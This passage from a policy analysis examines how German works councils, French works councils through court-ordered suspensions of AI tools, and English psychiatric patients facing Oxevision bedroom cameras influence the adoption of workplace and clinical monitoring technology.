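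The study supports one general claim about AI, that a council can change who loses out from a new technology without keeping the technology out. But it doesn't show how large the effect would be for AI. Robots are expensive, stay in one place and mainly replace manual work, whereas a company can give AI to its whole office staff by subscription, and the vendor may change what the AI does every month. Councils in the robot study probably protected jobs through their rights over dismissals and transfers, but for AI their right over monitoring matters most. Plants with councils also hired fewer new people around the time the robots arrived, which put outsiders at a disadvantage.

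Robots may also be a favourable case. German workplaces with councils tend to have less digital technology than those without, although the pattern seems to reverse where many employees do physically demanding work. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason not to assume that councils have no effect on AI adoption. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker Voice and AI Adoption* describes worker voice in this area as largely unstudied. The project behind it runs until September 2028 and is combining company records with new employer surveys to find out how works councils affect AI adoption.

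### Employers' complaints of delay and cost

Markgraf (2024), writing for employers, argues that the right often thwarts their IT projects, because the Federal Labour Court applies it even to systems that only store data on staff or collect it unintentionally. The law firm Luther complains that some councils obstruct software on principle and exercise their rights just for the sake of it. This complaint is plausible because the right is so broad. A council that can hold up a spreadsheet can use the delay to get something unrelated, such as better shift times.

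Ius Laboris also criticizes the court's legal reasoning. The court says the right is meant to protect employees from monitoring that is disportionate or not justified by the employer's legitimate interests, but it doesn't weigh the employees' interests against the employer's when deciding whether the right applies. A narrower test would exempt harmless tools, but someone would have to decide which tools are harmless before the council had examined them. In the CallGuide example, the managers honestly believed the politeness score was fair.

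The process costs money even when everyone behaves well. If CallGuide saves €15,000 a month, the five-month delay costs the company €75,000. The expert adds €6,000 and the committee perhaps €25,000, for a total of €106,000, or about seven months of the tool's savings. A small company would find this harder to afford than a large one. In return, 200 people avoid being ranked partly by which calls they happened to answer, and the company avoids paying bonuses on that basis, though these benefits would not appear in its accounts.

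Neither Markgraf nor Luther measures how long such delays last or how often they occur, and lawyers mostly see the negotiations that go wrong. In the Weizenbaum Institute's survey, Krzywdzinski and Wotschack found disputes over pilots, experts and monitoring mainly where management did not regularly involve the council, which suggests that employers cause some of the conflict themselves. But managers may also avoid councils that have been difficult before. The researchers also found that employees accepted AI more readily where councils took part, although a good relationship between management and the council might explain both the participation and the acceptance.

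Advisers to employers seem to have reached a similar conclusion. Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026) tells companies to work out early whether they need to involve the council. The CHRO Association's *Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany* (2026), a guide for human-resources executives, recommends doing so even before deciding to buy a system. It reports that negotiations are shorter when companies explain AI to the council before any particular system is under consideration.

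The association's summary, *A Toolkit for Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany* (2026), also advises companies to write agreements for categories of AI use instead of named products, because products change often. This would save both sides from negotiating every update. But the council would be agreeing in advance to tools that neither side had seen, and an expert who examined only the category "call assistance" would not have found the problem with the complaints line.

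## French works councils and court-ordered suspensions

Employers in France must consult an elected works council, the *comité social et économique* (CSE), before they introduce new technology, but unlike employers in Germany, they never need its agreement. Since early 2025, French judges have repeatedly suspended AI tools until employers finished consulting. One of those employers, the trade publisher Infopro Digital, switched its tools back on after about three months and promised only some staff training.

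### The duty to consult

The duty to consult the works council applies to companies with at least 50 employees and covers "the introduction of new technologies". According to Flichy Grangé's *Consultation with the Workers' Council before introducing AI technologies into the company* (2026), the employer may not deploy the technology during the consultation. The employer must give the council precise written information, enough time to study it and a reasoned reply to its comments. Afterwards, it must explain what it did about the council's opinion. The labour code separately requires consultation on techniques for monitoring staff, but adds only a duty to inform the council about recruitment methods.

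A consultation can delay a tool by a month, or by two if the council brings in an expert, according to Mondaq's *Employers anticipate the need for prior consultation*. If the council gives no opinion by the deadline, the law treats it as having given a negative one, so it gains nothing by staying silent. The Cour de cassation, France's highest court for employment disputes, applied a similar deadline strictly in *Arrêt du 8 juillet 2026* (2026), a redundancy case that did not involve AI. The council at Konbini, an online video publisher, had called in an expert it had no right to, and a lower court had given it 18 more days. The Cour de cassation cancelled the extension and held that the consultation had ended one month after it began.

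When an employer skips the consultation, the council can ask a judge for an urgent order. It has to show only that the employer has obviously broken the law, not that the tool is harmful. The judge can then order the employer to consult the council and to suspend the tool until it has done so. Judges usually add a penalty for each day the employer disobeys the order.

### The order against CS Group

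CS Group, a software company with 2,241 employees, lost such a case in January 2026. Two of its business units had been using Whoz, a program in which employees recorded their skills and produced CVs. The licence was due to end on 7 November 2025, and the company planned to replace Whoz with Cornerstone Skills and Napta. On 17 September it told its central works council about the plan, for information only. The council asked the same day for a consultation, an expert and a pause. It sued in November, and CS Group paused the roll-out until the judge ruled.

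The company argued that it was not introducing anything new, because Whoz had already used AI to generate CVs, suggest skills and search for synonyms, and the replacements did much the same. It added that employees could still choose whether to use them.

The judge accepted much of this. According to the Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre's *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 29 janvier 2026* (2026), Whoz did use AI, and the evidence suggested that the new tools' functions did not go substantially further than Whoz's. But part of that evidence was an email from Napta's supplier, which the judge thought proved little about Cornerstone Skills.

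CS Group lost because of how it meant to use the tools. The tools would cover every employee instead of two business units, and the minutes of the September meeting recorded that adoption would be "inevitable", which is hard to reconcile with free choice. The company also planned to use the data in annual appraisals, project assignments and training decisions. Management had told the council that it did not use Whoz in appraisals. Under the new plan, neglecting a Whoz profile could count against an employee in a performance review, whereas before it might have left them with a thin CV.

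The law firm CMS concludes in *Déploiement de l'IA* that a tool's effects now matter more than its technical novelty, and finds some of the reasoning in these cases legally debatable. Read strictly, "new technologies" would not cover CS Group's replacement of one program with a similar one. But that reading would let an employer consult once about a harmless use and later connect the same software to appraisals without consulting again.

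The judge set a penalty of €500 a day if CS Group failed to open a consultation, and another €500 a day if it failed to suspend the tools. Both penalties would start one month after the company was formally served with the order and run for at most 90 days. CS Group could therefore owe at most €90,000, or about €40 per employee. The council had asked for €1,000 a day. It had also asked the judge to enforce its choice of an expert, but the judge said this required a different procedure.

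Consulting in September would have delayed CS Group very little. Even with an expert, a two-month consultation would have ended around 17 November, ten days after the Whoz licence ran out. Instead, the company still had the whole consultation ahead of it at the end of January.

### Pilots, newsrooms and a broadcaster

Employers have tried several defences, and the main suspensions so far show how judges have answered them.

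| Decision | Suspended tools | Employer's defence | Daily penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanterre, February 2025 | Several AI applications | We are only testing them | €1,000 |
| Créteil, July 2025 | Generative AI at Infopro Digital | Generative AI is not a new technology | €1,000 |
| Paris, September 2025 | Generative AI platform at France Télévisions | It only gives safer access to tools already on the market | €1,500 for each of two orders |
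| Nanterre, January 2026 | Skills software at CS Group | The old software already used AI | €500 for each of two orders |

In the first Nanterre case, the employer told its council about the applications in January 2024 but refused to consult it. The council sued in June, and the employer opened a consultation on 26 September. In November the council went back to court because staff were already using the tools, as CMS's *Quand le CSE stoppe le déploiement de l’IA* recounts. The employer called this a pilot, but the judge found that all the employees concerned were using the tools at least in part, and treated the pilot as the first stage of deployment.

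An employer can probably still compare products with a few volunteers before consulting its works council. Lexplicite infers this from the Nanterre ruling and an earlier Paris ruling, from January 2024, about a platform on which employees recorded the time they spent on each task. In the Paris case, too, the company said it was running an experiment, but it had already decided to introduce a new system of that kind. The test is whether the employer is still deciding, so councils get a say at the pilot stage, before staff have reorganised their work around a tool.

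The Nanterre council also went to court on 19 November, a week before the two-month consultation period ended. The employer argued that the period had run out, but the judge relied on the date the council had gone to court. If the council had waited another week, it might have lost the suspension.

Infopro Digital publishes *L'Usine nouvelle* and *Le Moniteur*. Its management told staff representatives that generative AI was not a new technology and would not affect jobs or the organisation of work, according to the representatives' statement, SNJ's *Le tribunal dit stop au déploiement de l'Intelligence artificielle générative*. The Créteil judge held that AI's novelty was "not seriously contestable" and that AI could affect working conditions in the press. CMS's *L'IA suspendue* describes this as the first ruling to say expressly that an AI tool counts as a new technology under the code.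 The judge suspended the tools but let the company's working groups on AI continue. Infopro also had to pay each of two works councils €5,000 in damages.

The Paris case involved two tools at the public broadcaster France Télévisions, and the council won on only one. In 2025 the company switched Raiponse, a human resources chatbot in use since 2022, from an older language-processing technique to a large language model. The judge saw no need for a new consultation, because the council had given its opinion on the first version and had not shown that the new functions would affect employees. The council worried that wrong answers might lead people to give up their rights, but that risk already existed, because the old version had been right only about 85% of the time.

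MedIAGen, the other tool, gave staff access to commercial generative AI models and let them build their own assistants. About 800 people had been using it since spring 2024, and the company wanted to open it to everyone. It had noticed more and more staff visiting AI sites from work computers and wanted to protect its data. This is a serious argument against suspension, since people who lose a secure tool may go back to an insecure one. But according to the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris' *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 02 septembre 2025* (2025), France Télévisions had never consulted the council about MedIAGen and had presented the platform in its own documents as a way to make operations more efficient. The judge suspended the deployment without specifying whether the 800 existing users had to stop.

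Grégoire Loiseau, a law professor who works with CMS, objects in *Intelligence artificielle* that the judge ordered this consultation on a mere suspicion of risk. He argues that the platform had been in use for months, so there had been time to identify real effects on those 800 people. That is true, but France Télévisions was much better placed to study those effects than the council was. A council normally gets its expert and written information through the consultation, so it would be hard to demand detailed proof from it beforehand. Judges do not always order consultation, though. In February 2026, a Paris judge found that Microsoft's Copilot did not require it, according to CMS's *Copilot 365 n'est pas un projet important*.

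### The appeal ruling of May 2026

The Paris Court of Appeal supported the broad reading on 21 May 2026. It held that a technology is new if it is new to the company, however common it is elsewhere. The court considered it irrelevant that some employees had already used AI on their own initiative.

This was almost certainly an appeal in the Infopro case from Créteil. Flichy Grangé doesn't name the company or the lower court, but describes a specialist media company with rules on using ChatGPT and an in-house editorial assistant that could transcribe recordings, rephrase text and suggest headlines. The Créteil case concerned a trade publisher and tools for the same kind of work, and Infopro later disabled ChatGPT and a tool called Digi. Appeals from Créteil go to Paris, while those from Nanterre go to Versailles. An appeal by France Télévisions would also have gone to Paris, but its tools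 do not match the description.

If this is right, the Court of Appeal upheld the suspension more than five months after Infopro had finished consulting and reopened its tools. The ruling can help councils elsewhere, but it came too late to affect Infopro's deployment.

### What happened after the suspensions

The Créteil judge ruled on 15 July 2025. Infopro disabled Digi and ChatGPT in late August. Its staff representatives considered this a minimal reading of the order, which covered all generative AI tools. The consultation began in late September, and the two councils hired the same expert firm, which worked for two months. SNJ-CGT's *Déploiement des outils d’intelligence artificielle générative (IAg) à Infopro Digital* (2025), a statement by the representatives, reports that the experts found the company's plan largely incomplete and its employees poorly informed and untrained.

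Both councils gave unfavourable opinions. They had asked for a charter on the use of AI and for regular consultations during the deployment. Management refused both requests, promised a training plan and told staff by email that the two tools were available again. This counts as a delay on the outcome scale, and the court order clearly caused it, since management had refused for months to consult. The training plan may help employees, but it does not limit what the company can do with the tools. The representatives may have left out smaller concessions, though they had no obvious reason to hide a big one.

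On 4 May 2026, Infopro announced that it would cut all 19 permanent sub-editor posts. It planned five new posts, whose holders would have to work with AI across 26 titles. According to SNJ-CGT's *Infopro Digital* (2026), management justified the cuts by citing a "technological change", after arguing the year before that generative AI was not a new technology. The earlier consultation had not protected these jobs.

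The redundancies required a separate consultation, and this time a public authority intervened. The councils' side had been asking for documents for nine weeks, including details of how articles would be checked after the reorganisation. On 7 July the regional labour authority asked for many of the same documents and urged management to extend the procedure by at least a month. Three days later, management postponed the meeting where the council was due to give its opinion (SNJ-CGT's *PSE à Groupe Moniteur* (2026)). Redundancy plans of this kind need the authority's approval, so management had more reason to listen to it than to the council. The Brooklyn tenants had a similar advantage when their landlord needed a state agency's permission.

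There seems to be no public record of what happened to MedIAGen. The CS Group order and the lawyers' accounts of the first Nanterre case end with the suspension. So none of these cases is evidence that an employer changed or dropped an AI tool because of what a council said in a court-ordered consultation.

Court cases are a poor sample of French consultations, though. Councils sue employers that have refused to consult them, and those employers are probably the least willing to change their plans afterwards. If a company limits a tool during an ordinary consultation, the change doesn't appear in court records.

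### What a delay is worth

Solidaires, a French trade union federation, calls mandatory consultation "a central lever" in its guide to AI for staff representatives. On this view, an employer in a hurry will make concessions to finish the consultation sooner. The opposing view is that consultation is a formality, because an employer that knows it can reject the works council's opinion only has to wait for the consultation to end.

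The value of a delay to a works council depends mostly on whether the employer consulted in time. Suppose a company expects an AI tool to save it €40,000 a month from 1 June. If it opens a two-month consultation on 1 April, it loses no savings. If it launches the tool without consulting and a judge suspends it on 1 September, a two-month consultation will cost €80,000 in lost savings. In August, with a hearing approaching, the company might well agree to keep the tool's data out of appraisals if the council drops the case. The council's bargaining power comes almost entirely from the company's failure to consult, which a better-advised company would avoid.

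The penalty also has to be high enough. The imaginary tool saves about €1,300 a day, so a company that thought only about money would keep using it if the penalty were €500 a day, but switch it off if the penalty were €1,500. Few large employers would openly defy a judge for such sums, and the council could go back to court, but a low penalty still weakens the council's position.

A consultation can bring out useful facts even when the council has no bargaining power. In the CallGuide example, a French council's expert could also have found the unfair politeness scores, and an employer that wanted fair scores would have fixed them. But if the employer had still wanted to rank staff by score, the French council could only have objected.

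The view that consultation is a formality goes too far, since the law can make an employer disclose its plans and wait. But the Infopro case supports that view's main claim, that an employer determined to keep its tools can do so. Councils may get more from their right to be consulted by trading it for a standing agreement. *Webinaire IA* (2025), by Syndex, a consultancy that advises works councils, outlines an agreement on what information the employer will provide, when it will consult and what happens when a tool changes later. Such an agreement makes the council less likely to miss an important project and gives the employer a predictable timetable. An employer that expects no trouble has little reason to sign, so court-ordered suspensions may make these agreements easier to obtain.

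Some employers still dispute that they have a duty to consult works councils about AI. Despax (2026), in *Consultation du CSE sur l'IA*, reports that some managements describe AI as just another tool, an experiment or a technical upgrade. She advises councils to also invoke their right to be consulted on a project's environmental effects.

At RATP, the Paris public transport operator, a union that represents managers filed a formal complaint on 30 September 2026, which obliged the company to meet union representatives. The union's president, Fabien Renaud, told Redon (2026), in *IA à la RATP*, that RATP had provided information and held discussions, including a day on AI for all the unions, but had not held a formal consultation. The union also had reason to seek visibility, since staff elections were due from 19 to 23 October, according to ActuIA's *IA à la RATP* (2026). RATP uses AI in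 offices, transport operations and maintenance, but Renaud said the union did not know everywhere it was used. This is a practical obstacle to court action, because staff representatives can hardly ask a judge to suspend a tool they do not know about.

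## Psychiatric patients in England and bedroom cameras

Psychiatric patients in England have no equivalent of a works council, but the law gives each of them some control over their own care. About ten years ago, NHS trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals, began installing a camera system called Oxevision in patients' rooms. Many patients had little control over its use, and several trusts did not ask for consent. Some of those trusts now do. At least two trusts have removed cameras from bedrooms, while another has kept adding them.

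### What Oxevision does

Oxevision uses a wall-mounted infrared camera and software to measure a patient's pulse, breathing rate, movement and sleep (Wilkinson, *Do remote monitoring systems compromise patients' rights?*, 2026). It also alerts staff to unusual activity, and they can look at video of the room. Its maker, formerly Oxehealth, is now called LIO, a name some hospitals also use for the system. *‘Creepy’ Bedroom Surveillance Tech a ‘Clear Legal Risk’ for NHS Trusts* (Williamson, 2026) reports that about 40% of trusts use it in their mental health inpatient services, including some children's wards. Hits Radio's *Controversial cameras for monitoring mental health patients subject of inquiry* puts the figure at half, but that seems to include trusts that have since stopped using it.

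One argument for the cameras is that they disturb patients' sleep less. Staff have to check on psychiatric inpatients at least once an hour, day and night, according to The Canary. Between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. that means eight visits, or 32 for a patient checked every 15 minutes. With Oxevision, a nurse can measure a patient's breathing and pulse without opening the door.

The system could also get help to patients faster. If a patient starts to self-harm at a random moment between hourly checks, the next check will be 30 minutes away on average, but an alert could bring a nurse within a minute or two. This speed is the main reason to take the system seriously despite its intrusiveness.

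However, it is hard to get both benefits in full. Patients sleep better only if the camera replaces some of the visits, and trusts tell their staff that it must not. If nurses follow that instruction, the camera adds some safety but patients sleep no better. If nurses ignore it, patients see less of the staff caring for them, and their safety depends on somebody answering the alert. Elise Sebastian was 16 when she died in a hospital in Essex in 2021. Her family's lawyer says that staff had muted the alerts and left her alone for nearly 30 minutes. With hourly checks and no camera, the average wait for the next check is about as long.

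### The evidence on safety

LIO told Williamson that Oxevision had flagged 935 ligature incidents and 436 other self-harm events on wards in Essex. The company's head of patient safety, Laura Cozens, also credited it with helping to prevent falls on a dementia ward. These examples suggest that the software detects real emergencies, but they don't show how often staff would have discovered them in time anyway, or how many the software missed. Researchers would need to compare similar wards with and without cameras to find out whether the cameras make patients safer.

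NHS England, which oversees the health service, asked a mental health research unit funded by the National Institute for Health and Care Research to review the studies. The unit concluded that the evidence did not support using surveillance technology on psychiatric wards to improve safety or care, or to reduce costs. NHS England's *Principles for using digital technologies in mental health inpatient treatment and care* quotes this conclusion.

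This finding about the evidence doesn't prove that the cameras are useless. Serious incidents are rare on any one ward, so a small study can easily miss a real benefit. The same caution applies to a critique linked in Stop Oxevision's *Lampard Inquiry July 2026 hearings about vision based monitoring (Oxevision/LIO)* (2026). According to the critique's title, a meta-analysis, which pools the results of several studies, found no statistically significant association between Oxevision and four of five measures of patient safety.

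The deaths are hard to interpret too. EconoTimes' *Families Urge Essex Deaths Inquiry to Recommend Oxevision Suspension* reports that five patients monitored by Oxevision at one trust died by suicide or unexpectedly over two years, but notes that this does not show the system caused the deaths. To judge that, we would also have to know how many patients it monitored and how ill they were.

### Consent and mental capacity

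The Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that people aged 16 or over have the capacity to make their own decisions unless an assessment shows that they don't. Each assessment covers one decision, at the time it has to be made. The patient has to be able to understand the relevant information, retain it long enough to decide, weigh it, and communicate a choice. A patient may be too ill to manage their money but still able to decide about a camera. Neither detention in hospital nor an unwise choice proves that a person lacks capacity. Staff must also help the patient decide where possible, for instance by explaining the camera again once a sedative has worn off.

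NHS England's principles, issued in 2025, apply these rules to digital technology on wards in four steps:

1. If the patient has capacity, staff explain what the technology does and what happens to the data, and ask for consent.
2. If the patient lacks capacity and staff consider the technology the most appropriate, effective and proportionate option, they ask somebody with legal authority to decide. This can be an attorney, whom the patient chose while well, or a deputy, whom a court appointed. For a child, it can be a person with parental responsibility.
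3. If there is no such person, staff make a best-interests decision with the patient's family, carers or advocate, and record how they reached it.
4. If the patient's condition changes, staff assess capacity again. Once it has returned, they need the patient's own consent to go on using the technology.

Under the Act, whoever makes a best-interests decision must consider the patient's past and present wishes, the views of people close to them, whether the patient is likely to regain capacity, and whether something less restrictive would work. The decision must also be about the patient's own interests, so staff need another legal basis if they want a camera because a patient might attack somebody.

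The principles are less clear about a patient who has capacity and says no. They say staff should always seek consent and must explain how to withdraw it, which implies that a refusal counts, but they never explicitly require staff to leave the camera off when a patient refuses.

### One patient over a week

Nadia, an imaginary patient, arrives one evening during a severe manic episode. Every bedroom on her ward has a camera, which stays off until the patient agrees to it. A nurse explains this twice, but Nadia loses track within a minute, and a doctor records that she lacks capacity for this decision. She has no attorney or deputy to decide for her. She has just received a strong sedative, so somebody needs to check her breathing every 15 minutes. Her sister says on the phone that Nadia hates being filmed, but also that lost sleep makes her episodes worse. The team decides to use the camera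 until morning. Another team might reasonably have decided to have a nurse do all 32 checks in person.

On Tuesday Nadia is still confused, but the sedative has worn off. The team turns the camera off because her sedation was the reason for using it, and a lack of capacity is not a reason in itself.

By Thursday she can repeat the explanation in her own words. She refuses, saying she does not want staff to see her undressed. Her doctor thinks this is a mistake, but she has capacity, so the camera stays off and a nurse writes down what she said.

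On Saturday Nadia relapses, loses capacity again and needs another sedative. Her written refusal from Thursday doesn't automatically settle the matter, but it is recent, concerns this camera and was made when she could decide, so it should weigh far more than what her sister said on Monday. The team sends a nurse to check her breathing. On Sunday Nadia is well enough to be asked again, and she agrees to the camera at night as long as it is off during the day.

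Nadia's case takes five decisions in seven days. If six patients on a ward of 18 were as changeable as she is, staff would have to make 30 such decisions a week. On a busy ward they would probably miss some, so the default setting matters. If the camera is normally off, a missed assessment leaves Nadia unfilmed, but she may lose a check that would have helped her. If it is normally on, a missed assessment leaves her on camera after she has regained the ability to refuse.

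### Consent rules at four trusts

The Lampard Inquiry is a public inquiry into deaths under mental health services in Essex between 2000 and 2023. In February 2026, it asked other trusts how they used Oxevision so that it could compare Essex with the rest of England. *Summary of Oxevision Comparator Trust Evidence* (2026), a paper by the inquiry's lawyers for the July hearings, covers four of those trusts.

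| Trust | Where it uses Oxevision | Consent |
|---|---|---|
| North East London (NELFT) | Seclusion rooms, and suites where police bring people in crisis; no longer in most wards | On by default in these rooms |
| Oxford Health | 25 of 26 mental health wards, counting one due in June 2026 | Off until the patient agrees, but clinicians can override a patient who lacks capacity |
| East London (ELFT) | Seclusion areas of 13 wards | No standard process for asking |
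| South London and Maudsley | Nowhere since 2022 | Staff did not ask |

NELFT changed its rules the most. It began with a pilot in June 2021 in a seclusion suite, where staff isolate a patient who may be dangerous to others. A safety report that month considered risks such as wrong data and tampering with the sensor, and found none serious. Under the trust's first written procedure, staff had to tell patients and their families about the system but did not need consent. If a patient objected, the clinical team would discuss it and turn the camera off "if clinically safe to do so".

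By October 2023 the procedure required patients to opt in, and bedroom cameras were off by default. This did not slow the roll-out. NELFT had cameras in every bedroom on five wards by the end of that month and added another eight wards in the first half of 2024.

The trust reconsidered Oxevision in 2025, when it had to decide whether to renew the contract for four years. Its executives asked the trust's Relational Care Faculty for a review, which recommended removing Oxevision from every bedroom. The reviewers found significant safety concerns and too little evidence that the system achieved its purpose. They also found little evidence that patients' consent had been fully informed, voluntary and free from coercion, even though the trust had required opt-in consent for more than a year. One possible reason is that a patient who wants to go home may worry that staff will treat a refusal as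 a symptom.

The review also recommended phasing the cameras out of seclusion rooms and crisis suites. In January 2026, a second paper advised keeping them there under stricter governance to measure vital signs, and the trust has kept them. On the outcome scale, the cameras in NELFT's bedrooms count as removed after use. The summary does not mention patients having any role in the review.

Oxford Health, by contrast, asked for consent from the beginning, when it piloted the system in six rooms on a men's ward in 2017. In its report on the pilot, the trust complained that the supplier had not been open enough, and it twice suspended testing. It nevertheless extended the system to seven more wards in 2022 and later to its remaining forensic wards, which treat patients who may pose a risk to others. According to a 2024 report, feedback from staff and patients was generally positive, though a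 loss of clinical computer systems limited what the trust could measure. Some patients evidently like the cameras, or at least prefer them to a nurse opening the door.

In Oxford Health's seclusion rooms, staff can use the camera without consent if three conditions hold: the patient lacks capacity, the patient refuses physical checks or poses a significant risk to others, and the clinical team agrees. ELFT leaves more to its clinicians. It says that patients in seclusion are often too unwell or distressed to discuss consent, and that asking every time could delay monitoring and upset them further. This is a good argument in the first minutes, when the alternative may be several nurses holding the patient down to take a pulse. It is weaker a few hours later, if the patient has calmed down and could answer. Even then, a patient at ELFT cannot opt out unless the clinicians agree.

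South London and Maudsley's removal of Oxevision shows that not every removal should be counted as a success for patients. The trust had used the system in one seclusion room and in a single-patient unit, after making a best-interests decision for the patient there. It stopped in 2022 because the room closed and the patient's placement ended, and it reported no problems with the system.

Camden and Islington, a London trust, also withdrew Oxevision, but after public criticism. Pring (2021), in *‘Deep concern’ over high-tech system that allows ‘covert surveillance’ of service-users*, reported that the trust had introduced the system on a women's ward without patients' consent. The criticism probably contributed to the withdrawal, though the order of events alone does not prove this.

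### Miss B's complaint in Essex

Essex Partnership University NHS Foundation Trust (EPUT) is at the centre of the Lampard Inquiry. Sophie Alderman, an EPUT patient who was afraid of being spied on, killed herself in August 2022, aged 27. Her mother, Tammy Smith, told the inquiry that the bedroom camera had contributed to Alderman's paranoia. She also said there was no clear record that Alderman had understood or consented to it.

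Stop Oxevision says that a 2025 review of how EPUT obtained consent gave only "limited assurance", a term auditors use when controls are weak.

In spring 2026, the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about the NHS, ruled on a complaint from a patient known as Miss B. It found that EPUT had not asked for her consent, told her enough about the system, turned the camera off when she asked, or kept adequate records of why staff were using it. The monitoring had made her anxiety and fear worse. The ombudsman partly upheld her complaint and told EPUT to pay her £925 and change its policy. Williamson reported that the trust apologised to her.

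The award itself was not much of a deterrent. In *NHS Trust Spent Millions on Controversial ‘Spy Camera’ Tech* (2026), Williamson reported that one trust had spent over £2.4 million on Oxevision, nearly 2,600 times the award. But the ruling led to a rapid review. The minutes of a special board meeting, quoted by Stop Oxevision, set out the options of pausing the system or continuing with immediate controls. EPUT continued, but it now keeps the cameras off until a patient gives informed consent. It also commissioned a wider review.

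The new rule puts conditions on use, and the cause of the change is clearer than at any of the other trusts. EPUT already had the deaths, the inquiry and its own poor review to consider, but the ombudsman required a change, and the rapid review followed that decision. A patient's complaint changed the rule for the whole trust because an outside body investigated it, and few patients on a locked ward could arrange such an investigation themselves.

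### Consent and the decision to buy

Opt-in consent lets Nadia decide whether a camera films her, but not whether the hospital buys the system or spends the money on something else, how long the company keeps data, or whether managers use the cameras to justify employing fewer nurses. Those decisions affect her even if her camera stays off. She also cannot see whether it is off, which matters on a ward where some patients already believe that somebody is watching them.

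Rachel Harger, a solicitor who represents the campaign group Stop Oxevision, argues that consent "is not a cure-all". She thinks patients can meaningfully consent only to something that is clinically justified, and that otherwise asking them is a formality. This goes a little too far, since people reasonably accept treatments of uncertain benefit when doctors tell them about the uncertainty. By the same standard, a nurse would have to tell Nadia that a review for the NHS found no good evidence for the cameras. If staff leave that out, her consent is poorly informed.

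A collective decision has the opposite weakness. When NELFT removed the cameras from its bedrooms, it protected patients who might have felt pressed to agree, but it also took the choice away from anyone who would rather have a camera than a nurse at the door. If a group of patients voted to install cameras, the hospital would still need Nadia's consent. Patients therefore need a say both as a group and individually.

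Organising a collective say is also difficult. NELFT's first contract ran for three years, far longer than most patients stay, so most of the people the cameras will film are not yet on the ward when the hospital signs. Those who are there may be too ill to take part, or may depend on the staff whose plans they would be criticising. Former patients are the obvious representatives because they know what a ward is like and staff no longer decide whether they can go home. But those who volunteer may have had worse experiences than average, so a panel should include people who found the cameras reassuring.

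### NHS England's 2025 principles

NHS England's principles cover both individual care and purchasing. They forbid a "blanket approach", in which a hospital applies a technology to everyone on a ward. They also say that co-production, in which people who use a service work with those who run it, "must occur" at procurement, testing, implementation and evaluation. Hospitals must include people with experience as psychiatric inpatients and with differing views, and should choose suppliers that can show they involved such people in the design.

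The principles also require hospitals to assess the evidence before they buy the technology, and to measure afterwards how it affects patients. If a hospital wants to use the technology in a new kind of ward, it must repeat its assessments. Hospitals may not introduce the technology specifically to reduce the time staff spend with patients.

Co-production sounds like partnership on Arnstein's ladder, but the principles include no procedure for cases where patients oppose a purchase that managers want, and no penalty for leaving patients out. A German works council in that position could call in a conciliation committee. Patients could complain or go to court, where they would probably have to argue that the hospital had breached human rights or data protection law.

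More broadly, Stop Oxevision criticises national bodies for avoiding a clear position on Oxevision and passing responsibility to one another. Its *Whose job is it anyway?* (2026) argues that no safe or lawful service can include video surveillance of this kind. The principles are open to the criticism that they avoid a clear position. They never name Oxevision, and although they quote the NIHR unit's negative conclusion, they let a hospital buy a technology with little good evidence behind it, as long as the hospital proceeds with caution and tests the product independently before a full roll-out.

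NHS England could reply that the principles cover everything from monitoring tools to apps for patient feedback, and that a general rule should not ban one product. It could also point out that a few patients may benefit from a camera even if wards on average do not. These are fair reasons to let clinicians decide case by case, but not to let hospitals install cameras in every bedroom before anyone has shown that they work.

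The principles have probably had little effect so far. ELFT still had no standard way of asking for consent in May 2026. NELFT keeps its seclusion cameras on by default, which looks like a blanket approach to those rooms, although the trust can argue that everybody in seclusion needs close monitoring. EPUT introduced opt-in consent only after the ombudsman's ruling. NELFT decided to remove bedroom cameras for reasons that also appear in the principles, such as weak evidence and harm to therapeutic care, but the contract renewal prompted its review. In the inquiry's summaries, none of the four trusts describes patients helping to decide on a purchase. The trusts made most of those purchases before 2025, so they show why NHS England wanted co-production but not whether it works. Hospitals that have decided against buying cameras since then would also be hard to find.

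### The campaign, the staff and the inquiry

Stop Oxevision is a group of people who have used mental health services. In an early appeal, it called for a halt to the roll-out and an independent review of the system's legality and risks. It had no formal role in any hospital's decision, so it mainly tried to influence the bodies that oversee hospitals. It collected information from trusts, reviewed their policies, and sent the results to NHS England.

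Stop Oxevision says evidence at the inquiry's October 2026 hearings showed that its work had influenced a letter NHS England sent to trusts in September 2023. The campaign has an interest in claiming this influence, but the dates are consistent with it. NHS England had known of concerns since early 2021 at the latest, and it sent the letter three months after June 2023, when the campaign says its work began. NHS England later followed up with trusts and, after a review by the campaign, referred ten of them to the Care Quality Commission, the health care regulator.

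ELFT responded to the letter by reviewing its seclusion cameras, and concluded that they complied with its own rules. NELFT's opt-in procedure is dated about six weeks after the letter, so the letter may have prompted it. The campaign's members did this work unpaid. In October 2026 they published a mock invoice charging NHS England an "immense" fee for 40 months of labour.

Staff had more direct power than patients at every trust, and used it both for and against patients' objections to the cameras. NELFT's reviewers persuaded the trust to remove cameras from all its bedrooms, whereas a patient who objected could at most get staff to turn off the camera in their own room. The reviewers' reasons resemble the campaign's, but they may have reached them independently through experience of the wards. In Essex, however, staff failed to turn off Miss B's camera when she asked. A consent rule depends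 on the nurse on duty, who may have 30 such decisions to keep track of.

The Lampard Inquiry can demand documents and question witnesses in public, and it gave bereaved families and former patients access to both through lawyers. Much of what is known about the trusts' consent rules comes from the inquiry's requests. When its counsel asked Cozens whether filming a patient 24 hours a day was a very significant invasion of privacy, she answered, "Possibly, yes". The inquiry's chair, Baroness Kate Lampard, can recommend that hospitals stop using the cameras but cannot order them to.

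In December 2025, lawyers for Stop Oxevision and others asked Lampard to recommend that EPUT stop using Oxevision in bedrooms within three months. She wanted more evidence first. Patient Safety Learning's *Early Lampard findings could come within weeks* (2026) reported in October that she would make interim recommendations if she found issues that might pose an urgent risk to patients. On 20 October 2026, lawyers for the families asked her to recommend suspending Oxevision across England. Waiting for evidence is reasonable when a camera might save lives as well as endanger them, but in the more than ten months since the first request, the only new protection for EPUT's patients had come from Miss B's complaint.

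## Care-home residents' councils and people with dementia

Many care homes have a standing residents' council, which psychiatric wards in England usually lack. An American nursing home must consider its council's views and give reasons for its response, and a Dutch home needs its client council's consent for certain decisions. But there seems to be no published record of either kind of council deciding on AI monitoring. In the best-documented case, a camera trial in South Australia, residents or their guardians decided about individual bedrooms, and the published accounts mention no council. Many of the people residents' councils represent also have dementia, a difficulty that works councils do not have.

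### A right to an answer and a right to refuse

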